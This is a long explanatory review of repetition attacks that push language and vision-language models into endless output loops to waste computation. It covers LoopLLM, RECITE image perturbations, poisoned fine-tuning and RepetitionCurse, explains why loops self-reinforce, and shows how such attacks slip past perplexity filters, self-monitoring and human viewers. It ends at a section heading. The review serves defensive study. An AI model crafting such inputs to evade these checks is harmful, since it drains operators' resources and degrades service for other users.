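# Repetition-based denial-of-service attacks on AI models: how hard they are to notice and what defenders can do

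## What a repetition attack is and where it could be noticed

A repetition attack is an input designed to make a language model repeat itself, so that the request uses far more computation than it needs. The model writes the same word, phrase or sentence over and over and does not stop by itself. Researchers call this repeated output a loop. The attacker wants to slow the service for other people or increase somebody's bill, rather than obtain a secret or a forbidden answer. Repetition attacks are one kind of resource consumption attack, a class that includes any input or tampering meant to waste a model service's computing time, energy or money.

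Older denial-of-service attacks flood a server with traffic. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), stresses that the newer kind is very different because one well-formed request of ordinary size can make the model do a disproportionate amount of work. Filters that count requests or measure their size therefore often let it through. Much of the worry about these attacks comes from this, as does the claim that they are covert.

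### How an answer grows and how it ends

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model takes in the request and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The answer ends when the software picks the end-of-sequence token, a special symbol in the vocabulary.

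A model can stop on its own only by producing an end-of-sequence token. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the procedure for a translation model as a short program, and the only exit from its central loop is the end-of-sentence token. Operators also set an output cap, the largest number of tokens a model may produce in one answer, so generation stops at the token or the cap, whichever comes first.

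Each extra token requires another pass through the model, so longer outputs take more computation. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, measured energy use and response time in vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. They found both roughly proportional to the number of tokens generated. Later tokens take somewhat more computation because each is computed from a longer text, and Gu and colleagues warn that memory traffic and the batching of requests can keep response time from rising in proportion to the computation.

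Input length matters too, but the attacker's leverage lies mostly in the output. For an answer that runs all the way to the cap, the waste is approximately

$$\text{amplification} \approx \frac{\text{output cap}}{\text{normal answer length}}.$$

Suppose a normal caption takes 40 tokens. A loop that runs to the cap produces a hundred times as many tokens if the cap is 4,000, but only five times as many if the cap is 200. A large multiplier in a paper therefore depends partly on how the model was configured, as Gu and colleagues point out for every attack that reaches the limit. High caps have been common, at least in translation. The survey cites a count in which 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had a maximum of 500 to 600 tokens, far above their typical output.

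### Where the idea came from

The first attacks of this kind aimed to use as much energy and time as possible, not specifically to cause loops. Shumailov and colleagues, in work they revised in 2021, searched for inputs that did this and called them "sponge examples". On language models, these inputs often raised both energy use and time by a factor of about 30. A 50-character input to Microsoft's Azure translator raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The effect on image classifiers was much weaker, and Gu and colleagues report that a later study could not reproduce the original results and found at most about 3% more energy use on the classifiers it tested. The language-model results have held up better, mainly because an input can change the number of tokens.

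By 2024 the targets were chat models. In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) used an automated search to find a string of words that kept Meta's open model LLaMA-2 chat from finishing its answers. Its ordinary answers averaged 128 tokens, and the longest in 50 trials had 178. Under attack the average rose to 6,019, about 47 times as much. The search aimed for repetition, and the model did start to repeat, but it then broke out of its usual chat format and drifted into gibberish that did not end. The researchers remarked that it would have been better to implement a stricter limit on tokens per answer.

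In the same year, Gao and colleagues altered pictures so slightly that a person should not see the change, and four open vision-language models (BLIP, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4) then wrote much longer captions. Averaged over the models, caption length grew 7.87-fold on pictures from one standard collection and 8.56-fold on another. These "verbose images" are often cited alongside repetition attacks, and the survey by Gu and colleagues describes their output as repetitive. But the method encouraged varied text, so although the results are good evidence that an image can lengthen an answer, they are weaker evidence about loops.

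The clearest repetition among these early cases came from tampering with training data. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) first simply asked seven models for very long output, but the models mostly refused or stopped early, averaging under 2,000 tokens. The researchers then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains a model further on a customer's examples, and included a single poisoned example, at a cost of under a dollar. Afterwards, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini responded to requests for repeated text by generating output until they reached their cap of 16,384 tokens. Versions fine-tuned on clean examples had averaged 489 and 584 tokens. Scores on ordinary questions barely changed, so a routine quality test would not have revealed the problem.

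These results are all from models dating from 2024 or earlier. They show that the mechanism exists but provide little evidence of how a frontier model of late 2026 would respond.

### A captioning app, and who pays for it

In a hypothetical example, a company runs an app to which people upload photographs. The app sends each photograph to a vision-language model that another firm hosts, and always asks, "What is shown in this image?" It stores the captions in a database for a search function to use, and nobody reads them.

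The most obvious attacker is a user of the app, who controls only the image. A developer who calls the hosted model directly controls the whole request. If the app also attached web pages or documents, whoever publishes those would control part of the input without having an account. Someone who contributes training data, or who publishes a model for others to download, can plant the behaviour in advance. Gu and colleagues add tampering with a model's stored parameters, which can produce the same endless output.

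Attacks also differ in how much the attacker needs to know about the model. In the main verbose-image experiments, the attacker had full access to the model's parameters, which is possible with an open model but normally not with a hosted one. In other methods, the attacker sends queries and watches the results, or reuses an input that worked on a similar model.

Who bears the cost depends on the price plan. On a free plan, the provider pays for every wasted token. The provider also pays on a flat-rate plan, at least until the customer reaches a usage limit, because the fee is the same whether the answer has 40 tokens or 4,000. Shumailov and colleagues observed in 2021 that providers similarly set prices per query rather than by the energy a query uses. Per-token pricing moves the loss from the provider to the account holder.

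An attacker who holds the account therefore gains little, because they pay for every token of the loop at a price that presumably covers the provider's cost. They could still crowd out other customers by occupying shared machines, though how far that goes depends on quotas and scheduling. The captioning app is a much better target, because the uploader pays nothing for an extra caption and the app's owner pays for all of it. The provider can observe the model best, but it may have the weakest financial reason to look for loops because it earns money from the extra tokens.

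The waste can also affect people who have no part in the transaction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, list slower responses and unstable availability among the burdens that pass from providers to users. Attackers spend resources too. Gu and colleagues want researchers to count what an attacker spends once to make a malicious input, what each delivery takes and what is spent on failed attempts. They complain that most papers report only what the victim loses.

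### Five places to look

In this report, covertness means how rarely anyone notices an attack at a specified point of observation. The point matters because the same input can be invisible at one point and obvious at another.

| Point of observation | What someone could examine there | In the captioning app |
|---|---|---|
| Request text | The words of the prompt | The fixed question, the same every time |
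| Attached image or document | Pixels, file contents, hidden text | The uploaded photograph |
| Answer text | What the model wrote | The stored caption, which nobody reads |
| Service meters | Token counts, response time, energy, whether the answer hit the cap | The provider's logs and the app owner's bill |
| Model internals | Token probabilities and activations during generation | Visible only to whoever runs the model |

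The string that Geiping and colleagues found for LLaMA-2 was a jumble of unrelated words, which would have looked odd to anyone who read the request. In the captioning app, the company wrote the request text, so any sign of an attack in the input has to be in the photograph. Customers of the poisoned GPT-4o could have inspected every harmless request they sent without learning that anything was wrong, because the fault was in the model.

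Repetition attacks are hardest to hide from service meters, because making answers long also raises the token count, whatever the wording. But a count of 4,000 tokens doesn't show why the answer was long, and someone has to be watching who has an idea of what a normal count would be. Model internals could reveal more, such as activations that settle into a recurring pattern. Zhang and colleagues cite a detector that halts generation when it finds this pattern, but the app's owner cannot install one as a customer of a hosted service.

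### Perplexity, self-monitoring, classifiers and n-gram filters

Most published tests of covertness use one of four tools. Perplexity, often shortened to PPL, measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$ is the probability the model gave to each token on the basis of those before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2; if it gave every token one in a thousand, the perplexity is 1,000. Low values mean predictable text.

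A perplexity filter blocks requests whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested such filters on jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model break its safety rules. One version scored the whole prompt, and the other scored it in short windows to catch nonsense inside a long normal text. With five open models of about 7 billion parameters, the filters caught nearly all machine-made jailbreak strings. They also flagged ordinary instructions, on average 6% with the whole-prompt version and 9% with the windowed one, which the researchers considered too many for a filter that discards what it flags. The filters are designed for attacks that look like gibberish, so a fluent request can pass. A fluent repetitive answer would also pass if an operator applied the same filter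 to the output, because a sentence the model has just written ten times is very predictable and therefore has low perplexity.

Self-monitoring means asking a language model to judge whether a text is part of an attack. Input self-monitoring checks the request, and output self-monitoring checks the answer. The result depends on what the model is given. For example, if it receives only the question "What is shown in this image?" without the image, it has no evidence of an attack.

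A safety classifier is a model that checks requests or answers for harmful content, such as violence or instructions for weapons. A caption that describes the same dog on the same beach four hundred times contains no such content, so passing a safety classifier is weak evidence that an answer looks normal.

An n-gram filter is cruder. It flags or blocks text in which the same run of $n$ tokens recurs too often. With $n$ set to 4, it would count how many times each run of four tokens appears in the caption. The filter detects the symptom directly, but it can also catch repetition that users want, as in code, tables, lists and refrains. How well it separates the two depends on the threshold the operator sets for "too often".

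### The claim that fluent repetition escapes notice

The claim examined here is that a repetition attack can go unnoticed because its output is fluent. Each sentence in the loop is grammatical and may be true of the picture, so there is no gibberish for a filter to catch. Gu and colleagues make a more careful claim about attacks that lengthen output in general. They say that the change to the input is small, the output can stay plausible for the task, and a monitor that checks only task quality may miss the attack. They add that very long or repetitive output can make an answer less useful, which is a reason to expect somebody to notice. The claim that fluent output hides an attack combines three questions that need separate evidence.

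A defender could notice the attack in the request's text or in the attached image or document, before the model has written anything. In the captioning app, a person or program would have to tell the altered photograph from a normal one.

How noticeable a repetition attack is in the model's answer depends largely on whether the test scores single sentences or the whole answer, and on whether anyone reads that answer. A fluent sentence can score as normal even when the answer repeats it four hundred times and would look absurd to any reader.

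If the app's owner opens the database and finds a caption that repeats itself for pages, they may mistake an attack for a bug, because models sometimes loop with no attacker involved. A meter that shows only load also cannot distinguish an attack from heavy ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues describe the launch of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in early 2025, when heavy traffic and an underestimate of how much computing its long reasoning would need together saturated the available capacity and disrupted the service. They present this as a case of ordinary use, although DeepSeek reported malicious attacks on its services that same month.

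## Theory: why a loop continues and why its text scores as normal

Models also loop when nobody is attacking them, and researchers studied this as a fault in text generation for years before the attacks of 2024. Their work explains why a loop continues once it starts and why looping text has such low perplexity, which matters for any filter that relies on perplexity.

### How each repeat makes the next one more likely

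Suppose the model in the captioning app has written "A brown dog runs along the beach." and happens to start the next sentence with "A brown dog runs". Those words appeared earlier, followed by "along". Language models rely heavily on such precedents because a name or set phrase that has appeared once in a document often appears again, so "along" is now more probable than it was the first time. If the software picks it, "the" becomes more probable too. By the end of the sentence, the text contains two copies, which make a third even more likely.

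Xu, Liu and colleagues measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), using a 750-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia text. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. They repeated each one 100 times in a row and recorded the probability the model gave to every token in every copy. More than 90% of tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The average probability kept rising with further copies, then levelled off.

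The random strings reinforced themselves too, but the effect was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with. This helps explain why loops are often fluent. A model's own sentences tend to be probable, especially under greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most probable token. People rarely repeat a sentence back to back, and in the Wikipedia collection only 0.02% of sentences were repeated this way.

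Xu and colleagues recount that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had already observed a positive feedback loop in 2019, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. That observation counts against a simplification in a 2021 theoretical analysis by Fu, Lam and colleagues, which treats each token as depending only on the one before it. Such a model could repeat itself, but "the" would be exactly as probable after "along" on the hundredth repetition as on the first. In real loops, that probability rises as the text repeats.

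Researchers often describe the tightening in terms of entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible next tokens. At step $i$, with $p_i(v)$ the probability of token $v$, it is

$$H_i=-\sum_{v}p_i(v)\log p_i(v).$$

Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and high if the probability is spread over many tokens. In *LoopLLM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a model texts in which a short phrase appeared up to seven times, and let it write 50 more tokens. Once the phrase had appeared more than three times, entropy quickly fell below 0.05.

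Chat models behaved differently, because their input format separates the user's words from the model's. Li and colleagues found that up to 50 repeats in the user's part hardly changed the entropy of the answer, while a few repeats in the model's own earlier answer brought the entropy close to zero. So a request that contains many repeats may do nothing to a chat model, and an attack has to get the model to start repeating in its answer.

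### Why the answer does not end

The probabilities of all tokens add up to one, so if the next word of the loop has a probability of 0.95, all other tokens, including the end-of-sequence token, share the remaining 0.05. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it never picks the end-of-sequence token, and the loop continues until the output cap.

Many services instead draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which makes a loop more likely to break. If each correct token had a probability of 0.95, the model would copy a 20-token sentence without error only about 36% of the time. An error may not end the loop, because the text still contains many copies that make the model likely to resume repeating. An end-of-sequence token does end it. If that token had a 1% chance of appearing after each sentence, the loop would have about a 13% chance of lasting 200 sentences,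 or 4,000 tokens. With a 0.1% chance per sentence, it would last that long about 82% of the time.

To reach a high cap reliably under random sampling, a loop therefore needs both a likely next word and a chance of stopping that becomes very small, even at the end of a sentence, where stopping would be most natural. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LingoLoop Attack* that the kind of word involved also influences the chance of an end-of-sequence token.

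### What changes inside the model

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons that respond to repetition, where a neuron is a single value that a layer computes for each token. They let four small models (Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and the Japanese LLM-jp-3-1.8B) generate text freely and collected, from each model, 1,000 texts that had started repeating. They then compared each neuron's activity over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its activity over the 30 tokens after.

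A small number of neurons became much more active. In Gemma-2B, the activity of the top four kept growing as the repetition continued. In all four models, the largest group of these neurons was in the last layer, and a second group was in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle-layer group detects the repeated pattern and the last-layer group drives the copying, but they leave the difference between the two as an open question.

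Hiraoka and Inui also tested whether these neurons cause repetition. Switching them off in 100 new texts per model, from the point where the repetition had begun, reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. They conclude that the neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem. Switching the neurons on in texts that had not looped produced more repetition than switching on randomly chosen neurons. But the random neurons also caused many loops, so fairly unspecific disturbances seem able to push a small model into repetition. This may partly explain why attackers have succeeded with such different methods.

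Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied what they call the "repeat curse" using features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable property of the text. According to *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Yao, Yang and colleagues found repetition features mainly in the middle and later layers and reduced repetition by suppressing them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues add that signs of a runaway loop already appear in the first few layers. They also say that the earlier studies mostly used artificially constructed repetition, but this is wrong for Hiraoka and Inui, who used texts generated by the models themselves.

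### LoopLLM: an attack built on the mechanism

In a paper published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, Li and colleagues used self-reinforcement as an attack. An automated search finds a meaningless string that makes the answer start repeating when added to an ordinary question. One version of the attack aims for a single repeated token and the other for a short repeated phrase. Both the tokens and the phrases consist of symbols, whereas the claim about covertness concerns fluent sentences.

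They tested 12 open chat models of about 1 to 13 billion parameters on 100 ordinary requests. The largest was Llama-2 13B, with a cap of 8,192 tokens:

| Input to Llama-2 13B | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 298 |
| Request that also asks for an endless answer | 541 |
| Single-token attack | 7,439 |
| Phrase attack | 6,398 |

The abstract reports outputs of over 90% of the maximum length. In the full results, the single-token version passes that mark on eight of the 12 models and the phrase version on only two. Half of the models had a cap of 1,024 tokens and normal answers that averaged over 200, so the attack could not lengthen their answers even fivefold. Li and colleagues ran each input 16 times and counted an attack as successful if more than an eighth of the runs, meaning at least three, reached the cap. A 90% success rate therefore doesn't mean that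 90% of requests reached the cap.

The attack succeeded less often under greedy decoding than under moderately random sampling (52% against 74% on Mistral-7B). Greedy decoding keeps a model in a loop once one has started, but Li and colleagues explain that the loop may never start if its first token is only a close second choice. The success rule probably contributes too, because greedy decoding should give the same answer in all 16 runs, while random sampling gives the attack 16 separate chances to reach the cap three times.

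Li and colleagues developed the string on pairs of Llama models, then tested whether it transferred to hosted models. Their best success rates were 43% on DeepSeek-V3 and 37% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a cap of 2,048 tokens. Average answers grew from 341 to 927 tokens on DeepSeek-V3 (about 2.7 times the normal length) and from 437 to 894 on Gemini (about twice). These effects are much smaller than those on open models with full access. Both hosted models are old by the standards of late 2026.

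Zhang, Zhou and colleagues later ran the attack on two vision-language models. It caused loops in 100% of tests on InstructBLIP-7B but only 32% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Self-reinforcement may be common to language models, but some are much easier to push into a loop than others.

Li and colleagues tested a filter that stops generation when the same token occurs too many times in a row in the answer. On Llama-3 8B, it cut the success rate of the single-token version from 93% to 14%, but that of the phrase version only from 79% to 76%. A very simple rule therefore mostly stops the version that succeeds more often without a filter. Because the rule looked only for consecutive identical tokens, its failure on phrases is weak evidence of how an n-gram filter, which looks for repeated sequences of tokens, would perform.

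They also measured the perplexity of the requests and the entropy of the answers, without setting a threshold for either:

| Input | Request perplexity | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 69 | 0.278 |
| LLMEffiChecker (older attack) | 4,122 | 0.263 |
| Engorgio (older attack) | 6,728 | 0.285 |
| LoopLLM, single token | 42 | 0.082 |
| LoopLLM, phrase | 125 | 0.147 |

A perplexity filter would easily catch the two older attacks. Li and colleagues write that their requests score lower than normal ones, but this is true only of the single-token version. The phrase version averages almost twice the normal score. It would still pass a filter whose threshold is in the thousands. Whether it would pass a stricter one depends on how much ordinary requests vary, which we can't tell from an average.

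### A worked example of perplexity in a loop

Take a 20-token sentence with a perplexity of 20 according to a separate scoring model. Nine more copies follow, and the scoring model gives each token in them a probability of 0.95. With $P$ for the perplexity of the first sentence, $N$ for the total number of copies and $q$ for the probability of each repeated token, the definition of perplexity becomes

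$$\mathrm{PPL}=P^{1/N}\,q^{-(N-1)/N}=20^{0.1}\times 0.95^{-0.9}\approx 1.4.$$

A filter that flags only high perplexity passes this text, because its perplexity is far lower than that of the first sentence alone. More repetition lowers it further, to about 1.06 for 400 copies. For simplicity, the example assumes that token probability rises straight to 0.95, whereas Xu and colleagues found a gradual rise. But even if each token in the first three repeats had a probability of only 0.5, the perplexity of all 200 tokens would be about 1.7.

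The perplexity score depends on how much text the filter scores at once. If it scores each sentence separately, without the preceding text, every copy has the same normal perplexity of 20 as the first. If it scores all 200 tokens together, the perplexity is abnormally low, which a standard perplexity filter does not flag.

### Flagging very low values as well

The obvious defense is a two-sided filter, which flags text with unusually low or high perplexity. In *RepetitionCurse*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) considered a filter for low perplexity and rejected it. The attack's name is misleading here, because it uses a repetitive request but doesn't need the model to write a repetitive or even a long answer.

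The attack targets mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many smaller networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Operators often distribute the experts over several processors (GPUs), which works well when ordinary text spreads the work evenly. Repeated tokens give the router almost identical inputs, so it sends them all to the same few experts. The GPUs that host those experts become overloaded, and the others must wait for them before the next layer can start.

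Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. If each of eight GPUs hosts one expert, an even load gives each GPU a quarter of the tokens. In the worst case, an attack sends every token to the same two experts, so two GPUs process all the tokens, four times their even share. The actual delay is smaller, because the experts account for only part of the computing time. In Huang and colleagues' test with eight GPUs, the time to the first token rose by 61% when half of the requests in a batch were attacks and by 148% when all of them were. Other users in the same batch waited just as long.

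All of this happens while the model reads the request, so no check on the answer can prevent it. When Huang and colleagues tried the attack on commercial services, they limited every answer to a single token, and the average wait for Mixtral-8x7B still rose from 5.3 to 25.8 seconds.

To judge a filter on the request, they used Llama-3 8B to measure the perplexity of ordinary text, code and their own repetitive prompts:

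| Prompt length (tokens) | Ordinary text | Code | RepetitionCurse prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76.4 | 11.8 | 1.98 |
| 512 | 15.8 | 6.3 | 1.10 |
| 2,048 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 1.08 |
| 8,192 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 1.21 |

Huang and colleagues object that a threshold strict enough to catch the attack would also reject legitimate code and structured text. Their own averages make this seem less certain, because a cutoff of 2 would separate every attack average in the table from every code average and would also catch the worked example at 1.4. Individual files vary, however, and a long table of zeros or a log full of identical lines could easily score below 2. The objection is plausible, but they did not measure how many legitimate requests such a filter would block.

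They also object that the filter needs a second model to score every request before the main model starts, which takes up GPU memory and delays every user. This is a serious drawback for a service that promises fast responses. A two-sided filter on requests would also do little against LoopLLM, whose requests have average scores of 42 and 125, far from the low end.

### Applying the same idea to the answer

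An operator can calculate the perplexity or entropy of an answer with little extra computation, because the model already computes a probability for every possible token. Li and colleagues warn that tracking entropy during generation would require substantial extra computation, but this seems overstated, since the added arithmetic is small compared with a full pass through the model. A customer of a hosted service would need either access to the token probabilities or a second model.

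Legitimate repetition is still a problem, and it may be worse for answers than for requests. Models write a lot of code, tables and lists, and a user may ask for the same line 200 times. Answers are also very predictable to the model that wrote them. When the software samples from the model's own probabilities, the average entropy is roughly the logarithm of the perplexity the model would assign to its own answer. If Li and colleagues used natural logarithms, their ordinary answers would have a perplexity of about 1.3, compared with 1.2 for the phrase attack and 1.1 for the single-token attack, so a filter that flagged any perplexity below 2 would flag nearly all answers, including ordinary ones.

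So a threshold from one scoring model can't simply carry over to another, and an average over the whole answer is probably the wrong measure. How long the text stays predictable looks more useful, because an ordinary answer usually contains some points where several continuations are reasonable, whereas a loop can run for thousands of tokens without one. Li and colleagues propose stopping generation when entropy settles at a low level, which would use this difference, but they did not test it as a filter. It could still interrupt a model that is reproducing a long document as the user asked. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report that legitimate repetition and runaway loops differ inside the model, so internal signals may work better than token probabilities alone.

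How much the false alarms matter depends on the service. The captioning app has no reason to produce code or tables, and its captions normally take about 40 tokens. Its operator could stop any answer that stays highly predictable for a few hundred tokens and lose very little. A general-purpose assistant that writes software would need a much more cautious rule, so a loop would run longer before the rule stopped it.

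## Tests of the request: perplexity, self-monitoring and human viewers

A rule that interrupts a looping answer acts only after the model has wasted some computing time. A filter on the request could prevent all of that waste if it recognised the attack before the model wrote anything. The most direct evidence that a repetition attack can pass such filters comes from *Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models*, by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025). (This Gao is a different person from the lead researcher on verbose images and poisoned fine-tuning.) Their attack, RECITE, slightly changes a picture and leaves the text of the request unchanged.

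### An attack hidden in a picture

RECITE starts from an ordinary picture and the caption a vision-language model normally writes for it. A program then uses the model's parameters to adjust the pixels little by little until the model is likely to begin its answer with repetition. Self-reinforcement keeps the repetition going. The model repeats a single word in one version of the attack and a whole sentence in the other.

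Gao and colleagues tested both versions against seven models from three open families, using 50 pictures from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They describe the models as state of the art, but the largest has 32 billion parameters, and none is near the frontier of late 2026. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was still going when they cut it off at 500 tokens.

| Model | Word loops succeeded | Sentence loops succeeded | Normal caption (tokens) |
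|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 100% | 54% | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 98% | 44% | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 90% | 36% | 197 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 98% | 38% | 40 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 78% | 16% | 34 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 98% | 72% | 39 |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 96% | 64% | 38 |

Word loops succeeded 94% of the time on average and sentence loops 46%. The claim that fluent output hides the attack depends on the sentence loops, because a caption that repeats "flowers flowers flowers" for pages is not fluent. Gao and colleagues attribute the lower success rate of sentence loops to the more complex structure of a sentence and a slower search. Success rates levelled off as the search went on, so more searching probably wouldn't close the gap. Within each model family, the larger models resisted both kinds of loop better, but three families are too few to predict what a much larger model would do.

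An attacker who has a copy of the model can test each picture before using it, so a low success rate mostly means more preparation. The search took 15 to 61 seconds, depending on the model, compared with 29 to 105 minutes for an older method that searches for attack text. Even at the 16% success rate on LLaVA 13B, finding a working picture would take about six minutes if failed searches take as long as successful ones.

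Someone attacking a hosted model usually has no such copy. Gao and colleagues show examples of RECITE working on online demos at Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, but they deliberately did not test production systems. We therefore can't tell from their results how often a picture made for one model would work on a commercial service.

### Checking the headline numbers

Answers were capped at 2,048 tokens and averaged 2,021 to 2,048 tokens for word loops and 1,427 to 2,048 for sentence loops. These averages must leave out most of the failures. On Qwen2.5-VL 3B, sentence loops succeeded on only 54% of pictures, yet the average answer was the full 2,048 tokens, which would be impossible if the average included the other 46%. On LLaVA 13B, counting each failure as a normal caption would lower the average from 1,427 tokens to about 257.

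Most loops that passed 500 tokens continued to the cap. The exception was again LLaVA 13B. In two of the three variants tested, only about half of its sentence loops that passed 500 tokens reached the cap. So sentence loops on this model were hard to start and fairly likely to end by themselves.

The abstract reports that RECITE increased response latency by over 26 times, but in the body of the paper this figure refers to output length. Measured response times rose by different factors:

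| Model | Normal time | Time under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 2.82 | 87.56 | 31-fold |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1.75 | 96.08 | 55-fold |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 190.95 | 1,154.76 | 6-fold |

Gao and colleagues write in the text that latency rose more than 54-fold, but this is the result for the worst-affected model. The 6-fold figure may not be typical either. InstructBLIP took about 100 times as long as LLaVA to write an ordinary caption of the same length, so something besides the attack was probably slowing it down.

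The abstract also mentions a 20% increase in GPU utilisation and memory consumption. In the measurements, GPU utilisation rose by 3 to 10 percentage points and memory use by 0.4 to 10. The only increase of about 20% was the relative rise in GPU utilisation on Qwen2.5-VL 3B, from 47.5% to 57.5%.

These multipliers also depend on the 2,048-token cap. Gao and colleagues note that commercial models allow much longer answers, up to 128,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5. A loop of that length would be 3,200 times as long as a 40-token caption, but they did not test whether RECITE could start one in GPT-5.

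### Trying to break the loop

Gao and colleagues found that two standard settings, temperature and the repetition penalty, did not reliably end RECITE's loops. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, but the most probable token's lead grew as the loop continued, so random sampling almost never picked anything else. The repetition penalty lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. It had a slight effect early on, but the accumulated repetition soon outweighed it.

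In one example, the model was repeating "flowers". When a penalty lowered that word's score, the scores of close variants such as "flower" rose, and the model kept repeating the same idea. Such a loop would still look absurd to a reader, but it could be harder to catch with a filter that counts exact repeats.

Gao and colleagues then built a stronger penalty. It looks at a sliding window covering the most recent part of the answer, counts how often each short run of tokens recurs there, and changes the scores of the tokens in the most frequent run:

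$$l'=l\,(1+\alpha f_{\max}).$$

Here $l$ is the model's score for a token, $f_{\max}$ is the number of times the run occurs, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a positive $\alpha$, the formula penalises tokens with negative scores, such as log-probabilities, but makes tokens with positive scores more likely. Anyone who implements it therefore has to check which kind of score the software uses.

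The method cut the average length of attacked answers by more than half, and by up to 95% in some cases. Changing how the software picks tokens can therefore weaken the loops, even though the standard penalty failed. But an answer cut to half of 2,048 tokens is still about 25 times as long as a normal 40-token caption. The average length of ordinary captions hardly changed, at most from 41.8 to 40.1 tokens. Captions are an easy test for false alarms, because they rarely contain code, tables or lists. Gao and colleagues warn that a strong penalty can damage normal answers.

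### Text filters that never see the picture

To test how hard RECITE is to notice, Gao and colleagues measured the perplexity of its request text with two language models. They compared it with ordinary requests and with text attacks from an automated search, similar to the string Geiping and colleagues found for LLaMA-2.

| Scoring model | Ordinary requests | Optimised text attacks | RECITE |
|---|---|---|---|
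| Llama | 202.4 | 5,104 | 42.8 |
| Qwen | 200.7 | 17,212 | 40.5 |

A perplexity filter would easily catch the text attacks but pass RECITE, because it scores only the text, and RECITE's text is a normal question about a picture. The same question attached to an unaltered photograph would get exactly the same score, so no threshold could separate the two. The test therefore confirms that the attack is not in the text, but it doesn't measure how well the picture hides it.

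Gao and colleagues also treat RECITE's score as a sign of concealment because it is lower than that of the benign requests. A simpler explanation is the choice of benign requests, which appear to come from three text-only test sets, MMLU (exam questions), HumanEval (programming tasks) and GSM8K (school mathematics). A plain question about a photograph may well be more predictable than a mathematics problem. The right comparison would have been with ordinary questions about ordinary pictures, and the difference would then have been about zero.

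Their second test was input self-monitoring, and they recorded only whether the judging model passed an 80% recognition threshold. With both Llama and Qwen, the judge passed the threshold for the text attacks but not for RECITE. Without the underlying rates, we can't tell whether it recognised none of the RECITE requests or 79% of them. We also don't know how often it would have flagged harmless requests.

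Gao and colleagues describe the judge as assessing prompts and don't mention giving it the picture. If it received only an ordinary question, it was correct not to flag anything.

Gao and colleagues argue that small changes allow RECITE to evade anomaly detectors, but they ran no detector on the images, the only part of the request that contains the attack. They also did not test whether resizing or compressing an upload, as many apps routinely do, would remove the effect. They did not monitor the answers either, where a word repeated 2,000 times would have been much easier to find.

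In a further experiment, the researchers put the repetition in the text of the request instead of using a picture. The version with the most repetition started word loops in 50% to 100% of cases and sentence loops in 24% to 100%, but anyone reading the request would notice the repetition. With a picture, the attacker can get a similar effect without repetition in the text.

The result also seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that repeated text in the user's part of a chat has little effect. The two groups used different models and measured different things, and the exact position of the repeated text could also explain the difference.

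### What the viewers saw

Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people to compare original pictures with altered versions. They rated, on a five-point scale, whether the two looked the same, shared visual features and had the same meaning. They also rated copies with added white noise and copies damaged by compression. RECITE's altered pictures scored higher than both on all three questions.

In another task, the viewers chose which of the three altered versions showed the strongest signs of an attack. They chose RECITE's picture 6.88% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. (This matches 11 of 160 choices, if each viewer made four.) Such a low share means that the noise or compression was usually visible enough for viewers to choose one of those pictures instead. They might have chosen RECITE's picture far more often if the other two had been unaltered photographs.

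The 6.88% is therefore not a detection rate. To measure one, the researchers would have to show people single pictures, some altered and some not, and ask whether each had been altered, so that viewers could also be wrong about a clean picture. The side-by-side ratings are better evidence that the changes are hard to see, because viewers could see the original and still rated RECITE's version as close to it. A moderator at the captioning company would have no original to compare, which should make the changes even harder to spot.

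So it's plausible that people would rarely notice the changes, at least in these pictures and at this strength. But the reporting could be more careful. Gao and colleagues write in their ethics statement that the research involved no human subjects, which is hard to reconcile with the 40 viewers.

### When the attack is in the words

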